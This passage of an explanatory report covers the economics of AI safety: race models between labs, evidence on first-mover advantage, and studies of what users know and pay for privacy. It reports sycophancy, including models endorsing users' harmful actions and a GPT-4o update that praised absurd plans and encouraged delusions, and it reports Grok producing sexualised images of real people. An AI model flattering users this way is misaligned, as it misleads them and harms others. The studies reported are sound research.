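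In the model, a company also has some power to slow its rivals. According to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, a company that convincingly commits to moving carefully should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals will ignore a promise that the company could easily drop. The article also suggests that a government project that put safety first could make private companies more cautious.

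*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a larger catastrophe doesn't discourage anyone from racing, because each player faces the same added loss whether or not it races. The $20 billion in the example is such a loss. If a catastrophe cost each company $1 trillion, a company would lose $200 billion by staying out and $184 billion by joining, so it would still join. Tan concludes that even smaller disasters that serve as warnings won't slow the race as long as the winner takes everything. The two remedies that work in the model are making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for all the players' losses and making the winner share the prize.

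The cancellation in the example is exact only because joining doesn't add to the danger. Suppose joining raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 22%. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the company still joins. If it costs $1 trillion, the added risk has an expected cost of $20 billion, which is more than the prize is worth on average, so the company stays out. The result also depends on whether the rival would go ahead regardless. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of catastrophe exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because players in that model choose before the race begins, while players in Tan's model assume that the other side is already accelerating.

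### When two companies can slow down together

Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether companies could slow down without such an agreement.

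In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full-speed development. Development is safe while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. While that company is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

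Suppose a company's own progress at full speed adds 10% a year to its profit, its rival's progress at full speed subtracts 6%, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both race, their profits grow by 4% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 2% a year. For simplicity, assume the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. There are then three cases.

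- If the risk is below 2% a year, the companies race. Even together they would gain more from the extra growth than they would lose from the danger.
- If the risk is between 2% and 5%, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. Each company would prefer that both slow down. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because slowing down would cost it 5% a year in growth and bring only a temporary reduction in the danger.
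- If the risk is above 5%, keeping pace is an equilibrium and always racing isn't. A company in the lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did, because the leader's capability determines the danger.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model, unlike in Tan's. Faster safety research and more patient companies also favor restraint. In the middle case, two companies with identical interests could end up either safe or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint also has to start early. If the companies are already far above the safety threshold, they keep racing even when both follow the cooperative strategy, because safety would take too long to catch up.

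Restraint also depends on companies seeing what their rivals are doing. AI companies have internal models that outsiders don't know about, so Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between building a model and deploying it publicly. During the lag, a company can secretly speed up and build a lead. In the middle case, restraint survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 8% a year, their formula gives a maximum lag of about seven months if the risk of disaster is 2.1% a year, and about six years if it is 3%. Outside evaluators who monitor a company's internal models could shorten the lag.

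Information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies can see a rival speed up and respond, which makes speeding up less attractive to begin with. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information makes the race more dangerous because a team learns how strong its rivals are and can only use this to decide how much risk to take.

But transparency doesn't always help, even when companies can respond. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops developing can't start again, and each company suspects that its rival might be one that never stops. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. At an intermediate level of trust, faster news about a rival can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Once news travels fast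 enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In these models, companies go too fast because each ignores the danger to others and wants to take the market from its rivals. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan's model has three labs and covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also means spending longer with dangerous models that nobody fully understands. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs also compete for commercial leadership,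 which the earliest lab is most likely to win. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. If a single rule covered all the labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%, which is simply the monthly discount rate. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger from its own research, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. The prize adds another 7.5%, because a month's delay makes the lab less likely to win. A racing lab therefore accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule. (These are percentages of cumulative hazard, a measure that adds up the risk over time.)

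In the model, the racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for them jointly, they finish in 69 months and the chance is 6%. They then put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, but this is eventually enough because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A milder rule that delays the labs by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

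If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, the labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest for the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds of winning. The contest also matters less when AI is less dangerous.

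| | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

One lab can't reduce the risk much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it covered all three labs. The restrained lab removes most of the danger from its own AI models, but the other two keep racing. This result is less encouraging than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one company's commitment slows the others, though rivals respond in the same direction in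 both economic models.

If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs increase their capability research to use all of the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before. If all the labs published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the common pace. But in practice publication comes with delays, and it would also help foreign rivals.

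These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that behavior. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large role follows partly from this assumption. No strength of contest produces the assumed behavior if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The common rule is the best one for the labs, but it doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so 69 months could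 be too slow or too fast for society.

### Does being first pay?

All these models assume that a company gains by being early. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) argues that the first company could gain from a lead in technology, first pick of scarce resources, and switching costs. But a follower can copy the pioneer, learn from its customers, and take advantage of a change in technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt.

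Evidence from other industries on the advantage of entering first is mixed. Several early studies found that pioneers kept large market shares, but mostly left out pioneers that had gone out of business. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) included them by using historical records of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average market share for all pioneers was about 10%. The companies that led the market in its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) studied 13 drug brands and found that innovative latecomers could outsell the pioneer, while latecomers that merely imitated it did worse.

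In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give three reasons to expect a stronger advantage in AI. Users' corrections and unusual requests provide data for improving a model, which attracts more users. A lab with a better model can use it to write code and build the next model faster. And an AI agent that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. These mechanisms are plausible, and some have support from competition authorities in Britain and Portugal, but none of this shows how much a lead is worth.

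OpenAI's early lead with business customers didn't last. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's share of businesses' use of language models had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's had risen to 32%. But only about 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, and most had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, so launching early may still help a company keep its customers. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, which could bias its figures, and they don't show whether OpenAI would have done even worse by launching later.

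Evidence about pioneers who were years ahead is a poor guide to the effect of an eight-week delay. A short lead probably matters less than a long one, but it can still be worth a lot if the prize is large. In the contest that Gan assumes, falling eight weeks behind two level rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 30%. If the prize is worth $8 billion, those three percentage points are worth $240 million, as much as the rival takes from the developer in the eight-week example. Nobody has measured how much a delay changes the odds in practice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the gains from winning may also be smaller than supporters of racing think.

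Being first can be a disadvantage if rivals learn from the first company's mistakes. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies can either release their AI now or test it and release it later. A company that releases early gets a larger market share, but its release shows its rival whether similar technology is safe. If the risk of a dangerous product is fairly low, both companies may rush. At a higher risk, each may wait for the other to go first, even when they would make more money together if both released early. At a still higher risk, neither releases early. The model assumes that a company can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm, so it doesn't cover irreversible disasters.

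In this model, companies have more reason to rush when their technology is similar. A company gains a lasting lead only if its own product is safe, and that lead is worth most if the rival's product is also safe, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. Products built in similar ways are more likely to be safe together. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which a company rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, which they compare to a fear of missing out, although the companies could just as well both wait.

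The delay caused by safety work matters as much as the value of a lead. A company that expects its safety work to attract customers, as the firms in Tsoy's model do, has less reason to cut that work in a race. The race models fit best when testing delays a release and customers can't see the result.

### People playing race games

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that a group of academics has run since 2019, players act as company executives and government leaders. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies generally end up racing each other, and that players often promise governments safety while giving it low priority internally. But the game's designers chose the scenario and rules, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the racing results from those choices.

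Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a more controlled version online, with 338 participants in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In each round, both companies chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

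In an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 7 if it was 90%. Players should therefore have been much more careful in the high-risk groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, did behave differently from the other two. It chose Unsafe more often according to most of their statistics, but the difference is reversed in one figure caption.

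The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players copied their rivals, with the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The effect in the paper's title, that players who fall behind take more risks, was weaker. It appeared mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, the patterns are more likely to be due to chance, and another experiment would need to confirm them.

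The copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. But the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a danger they share. The participants were also members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing for small stakes, while a real company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would choose Unsafe without one.

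## Experiments and surveys on what users know and want

Economic models of AI markets depend on assumptions about what buyers know and what they would pay for safety, such as the $9 a month that a safe assistant was worth to each buyer in the subscription example. Researchers have started to measure both with surveys and experiments. Buyers can reward a careful company only if they know which products are risky, care about the risk, and act on it when they choose or pay. It matters which of these conditions fails, because a warning may help people who don't know about a risk but does little for people who know and don't mind.

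### What users know

Most users know little about how AI companies treat their data. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. The answers were weighted to match the ages and education of American AI users. About 60% did not know whether the company behind their assistant trains its models on their conversations. Since many users cannot answer a yes-or-no question about a company's policy, they probably know even less about a model's dangerous abilities.

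People who lack this information use rough clues instead. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, recruited without mentioning security or privacy. Fourteen had picked an AI tool largely because it was popular, and ten of those took its popularity as a sign that it protected users. One reasoned that a problem with ChatGPT would affect everybody else too, so it was fairly safe to use. Fifteen had looked at companies' own documents, but thirteen only skimmed the text and the other two had an AI summarise it. The sample is too small to show how common this reasoning is.

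Popularity is some evidence that a company is careful, since a company with many customers has more to lose from a scandal. But it doesn't reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet. Relying on it also helps whichever company is already ahead, regardless of how careful it is.

Grossman and Milgrom's disclosure argument works only if buyers assume the worst about a company that tells them nothing. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people how much they trusted an invented smart fridge and voice assistant, then showed them labels rating each product's data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. People trusted the unlabeled products about as much as those rated intermediate. A company with poor security would therefore do better by staying silent than by disclosing its rating. But participants judged the unlabeled products before they had heard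 of the labels, so they had no reason to find a missing one suspicious.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 846 people, most of them living in Britain. All of them were told that some AI systems had earned a certificate for trustworthiness, and those who also saw a certified system trusted an uncertified one less and were less willing to use it. This supports the disclosure argument, but the researchers stated outright that the uncertified system had no certificate, and a real company is unlikely to point that out about its own system.

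### From concern to dollars

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, and the level of concern was similar across demographic groups. But only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou thinks the gap comes mainly from a lack of information. The survey counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. People who knew their assistant's training policy had taken about a third of a step more than people who didn't, after adjusting for concern, education and other differences. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only a sixth of a step more. Zou's explanation is plausible, but people who already want to protect their data have a reason to look up the policy, so their caution could have led to the knowledge rather than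 resulted from it. All the factors together explained only 18% of the variation in how many steps people took.

To find out what privacy is worth to users, Zou ran a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between invented products whose features and prices vary at random. Participants saw six pairs of AI plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content.

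Zou compared each feature's effect on participants' choices with the effect of adding a dollar to the price, so participants never had to name a price themselves. The method gives each plan a score, *V*, which falls with a higher price and with each unwelcome feature. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is *e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))*.

Suppose each dollar lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.448. These weights are invented but close to Zou's results. If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, about 61% of people choose the one without it. That share falls as the plan without review gets more expensive, and reaches 50% when it costs $11.20 more than the other (0.448 divided by 0.04). This price difference is the estimated willingness to pay to avoid human review. The same calculation gave these monthly values for the three features.

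| What users would pay to avoid | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on their conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The pattern makes sense, because people valued privacy more when the task was more sensitive. The amounts are less believable. Only 25% of ChatGPT's users and 12% of Gemini's had bought their own paid plan. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay per month for AI agents that took over various tasks, and the median was $8.99 for help at work, $5 for personal finance and $2 for emotional support. If both sets of figures were right, people would value avoiding human review more than having an AI agent for their work.

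The two studies questioned different people in different ways, so the comparison is rough. But Zou's method is likely to give high figures. Participants compared two hypothetical plans with each privacy feature listed next to the price, which people rarely see when they sign up for a real assistant, and they didn't have to pay for the plan they chose. Zou also excluded answers in which people chose neither plan, so the estimates describe people who would accept one of the two. Zou presents the dollar amounts as relative values, not market prices.

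In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month, but trust did not predict how much they would pay. If the same is true of trust in a particular company, a reputation for safety could bring in customers even if it didn't let the company charge them more.

So far, trust has not determined which assistant leads the market. Of the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both ChatGPT and Claude for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for only 7%. Among people who had used Claude, 76% ranked it in their top three, compared with 41% of those who only knew of it. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who trust it may be more likely to use it. If use builds trust, a careful company has to win customers before they can see a reason to prefer it.

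### Bids with real money

People answer more carefully when they have to pay. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people earned coins by shopping on a simulated website, and the researchers later exchanged the coins for money at 50 to the dollar. A standard basket earned a participant 20 coins. A basket chosen by a personalised AI earned 35, but required sharing personal data with the AI. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge the participant 30 coins more.

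For participants who knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, personalisation was worth 26 coins on average (35 minus 30% of 30), 6 more than the standard basket. About half of them chose personalisation. That share was no lower than in a comparison group that faced a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak, so the threat to privacy made no measurable difference.

Other participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Among them, 56% of the comparison group chose personalisation, compared with 42% of those who had to share their preferences and 34% of those who had to share their age, gender and income range. Real users face this kind of vague risk, so a company that could credibly state the probability might win customers even if it wasn't zero.

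Participants then bid for a label that would protect them from leaks in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 15 coins to someone. If they bid 20 and the price is 18, they overpay, and if they bid 10 and the price is 12, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them.

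The label could never be worth more than 15 coins, because a participant could always avoid a leak by taking the standard basket, which paid 15 coins less. People who had used the personalised AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, or about 35 cents, compared with 13.6 for those who hadn't. AI users who knew that the chance of a leak was 30% bid 17.3, although the label was worth just 9 coins to a user with that information who cared only about money. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for a trustworthy privacy label, and that companies offering one need not be at a disadvantage.

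The bids don't fully support that conclusion. The comparison group had no privacy at stake and bid about as much to avoid its random surcharge, so people seem to have been paying for financial certainty. The experiment also allowed bids of up to twice the most the label could be worth, so random bids would average 15 coins, the same as bids from people who judged its value perfectly. Random bidding can't fully explain the results, because it wouldn't produce the difference between users and non-users. The label in the experiment also worked perfectly, which can't be guaranteed for any real AI label.

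Participants could change their bids after learning whether a leak had happened. Those whose data had leaked wanted more protection and raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while people in the comparison group who had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs.

### Putting a price on safety itself

It is hard to find experiments that measure what people would pay for a safer AI model, for instance by offering a more thoroughly tested one at a higher fee. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) is a registered plan for a discrete-choice experiment with about 5,000 Americans. The features it varies include the provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee, but not safety. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to bid for weekly subscriptions to different AI models, under rules similar to those in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. The same method would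 work for a model with an independent safety certificate.

The closest available evidence comes from studies of labels. Pfeuffer's participants said they would accept a larger price increase for a product when its label showed a bigger advantage in data security and privacy. De Almeida and colleagues tested a broader certificate of trustworthiness but did not ask about prices. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applicants. The certificate raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, with 846 people recruited to represent the British population, the increase was only about half a point.

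People may respond to how a label looks as well as to what it certifies. In another experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, with 232 participants, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, although neither came with test results. If real buyers behave the same way, a company could gain trust more cheaply by improving its label than by improving its product. The certificate also raised trust about as much for a music recommender as for a system that screens job applicants, so people didn't seem to rely on it more when they had more to lose. However, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found a stronger effect when the stakes were high. They also found that labels could ease worries about privacy, but worries about how well an AI performs were harder to address.

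Most of this research therefore has to use privacy as an imperfect proxy for safety. Most people understand what it means for a stranger to read their messages, but few can picture what a safety evaluation prevents. Privacy and safety can also conflict. Zou's participants would pay most to avoid human review, yet AI companies have staff who read some conversations for safety reasons. A company that gave its users complete privacy might please them but find it harder to notice a user planning a crime.

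These studies are also about individuals, while employers buy much of the AI that people use. In Zou's survey, only 28% of people with a paid plan for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, paid for it themselves, and an employer or school paid for the rest. A large business can hire experts to question a supplier and can demand compensation in the contract. Moreira Tomei and colleagues observed that businesses hesitate to adopt AI whose risks they can't measure, so businesses may well pay more for safety than consumers would.

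### When users like what harms them

Better information should help when a product has a hidden defect, because buyers who learn about the defect will want to avoid it. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. Better information may not help with this problem, because users already see the flattery in the model's replies and many of them like it.

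In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 leading AI models 11,587 messages in three sets and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average.
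- On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked posts in which the forum's verdict went against the writer, so the human rate was zero by design.
- On statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans". The figure seems to be the average of the three results, which would make it a gap of 49 percentage points.

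They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and registered their plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that did one or the other. Afterwards, those who had talked to the supportive AI were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages if the AI had criticised them, compared with 50% if it had supported them.

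Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the AI for similar questions. Many described the AI as objective or fair. Some of the harm falls on people who never used the product, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the harmful feature also brings users back.

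Other studies found a similar preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed the flattery. Some felt it made the AI's feedback worthless, while others found it helpful for their mental health.

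Warnings change what people think of a sycophantic AI more than they change its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the AI and their wish to use it again, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A warning like this could drive a few customers away from a sycophantic product, but it would do little to reduce the product's influence on those who kept using it.

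A different kind of message may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who saw on-screen prompts about AI risks became more critical of individual answers. Of 45 participants, 27 said afterwards that they were more cautious or less trusting even without the prompts, but overall trust in chatbots stayed much the same. Warnings can therefore protect users without giving companies much reason to change their products.

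There is also good evidence that users don't want unlimited flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about investing, sharing money and 28 other kinds of problem. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Talking to it still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

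Users found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. They suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary AI with two more sycophantic versions and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. The researchers then had about 400 people use the four versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email. People found the objective version less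 respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, but the study had only about 50 people per version in each task and could have missed a small difference.

These results are more compatible than the researchers' conclusions. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an AI that supported them to one that criticised them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people preferred ordinary sycophancy to an exaggerated form. Users seem to like roughly what they already have. A company therefore has little to gain from making its AI more flattering, but it could lose customers by making it much more candid.

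The harm done by the present level of flattery is harder to judge. The supportive AI in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. But Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without an AI, so they can't say whether talking to a typical chatbot about a quarrel is worse than talking to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, and found that the ordinary AI made people more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Their problems were mostly economic, though, and people may want flattery more, and resist it less, when they ask whether they have treated a friend badly.

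### Paying to protect strangers

Almost all of this research is about harm to the user. People who would pay to keep their own messages private might pay much less to protect strangers. In the eight-week example, testing the model costs $160 million and prevents $300 million of expected harm. If that harm would fall evenly on the world's 8 billion people, each person's share is less than 4 cents. If the developer had 10 million subscribers and they paid only for their own protection, they would contribute at most $375,000. To cover the cost of the test, they would have to pay $16 each, almost all of it to protect other people, and each subscriber could save the $16 by leaving the rest to pay.

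Some people would pay anyway, as shoppers do for Fairtrade coffee. Researchers could measure how many by adding another feature to an experiment like Zou's, such as whether an outside laboratory had checked that the model wouldn't help someone build a weapon. Respondents would probably overstate how much they'd pay to protect strangers, since they wouldn't be spending real money. If even the overstated amounts were very small, that would be strong evidence that customers won't fund this kind of safety work.

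## How customers and investors react to unsafe AI products

Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 show what users of AI assistants did when a company behaved in a way they might have objected to. All three are imperfect tests, because the market was growing quickly and companies choose which usage figures to publish.

### ChatGPT's flattery, withdrawn and then missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and encouraging people to act on delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that people who tried the new version before its release had tended to like it, while some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The company released the update on the basis of the users' response, a decision it later called a mistake.

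The complaints worked, but there is no sign that OpenAI lost many customers over the episode. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March and about 700 million in early August. Growth that fast could hide many departures, and a popular image generator released in March was bringing in new users. The flattering version also lasted only a few days, so people had little time to leave. OpenAI may have acted quickly because it expected to lose customers otherwise. If so, market pressure worked without causing a visible loss.

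In August, users complained about the opposite problem when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less inclined to agree with people. Many protested that they had lost a warm and familiar companion, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying users.

This fits the experiments in which people preferred a supportive AI to a critical one, but users missed more than flattery. They also complained about shorter answers and tighter usage limits, and a fault on launch day sent many questions to a weaker version of GPT-5. It is also unclear how many people felt strongly. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it and they had to select it manually.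 Still, it suggests that a fairly small group of vocal, paying users can change a company's mind.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk owned both X and Grok's developer, xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

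Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from about 14% in December to 18% in January, according to estimates from the data firm Apptopia reported by Reuters. A year earlier it had been about 2%, so Grok was already growing fast, and X promotes it heavily to its own users. The scandal may have slowed that growth. Some people may also have come because Grok would do what other chatbots refused to do. Monthly totals can't separate these explanations.

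Investors didn't pull out either. On January 6, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had been seeking. Most of the investors had probably committed their money before the scandal began, so the fundraising is weak evidence that they didn't care.

X first limited the image tool to paying users and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. Pressure from governments explains the change better than pressure from customers does. Like the pedestrian hit by the pizza van, most of the women in the pictures were not the people choosing whether to use Grok.

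### A boycott of ChatGPT

The clearest case of people switching assistants followed a dispute about military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on using the model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

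The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by about half, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. A few days later, OpenAI said it would add explicit limits on domestic surveillance to its contract.

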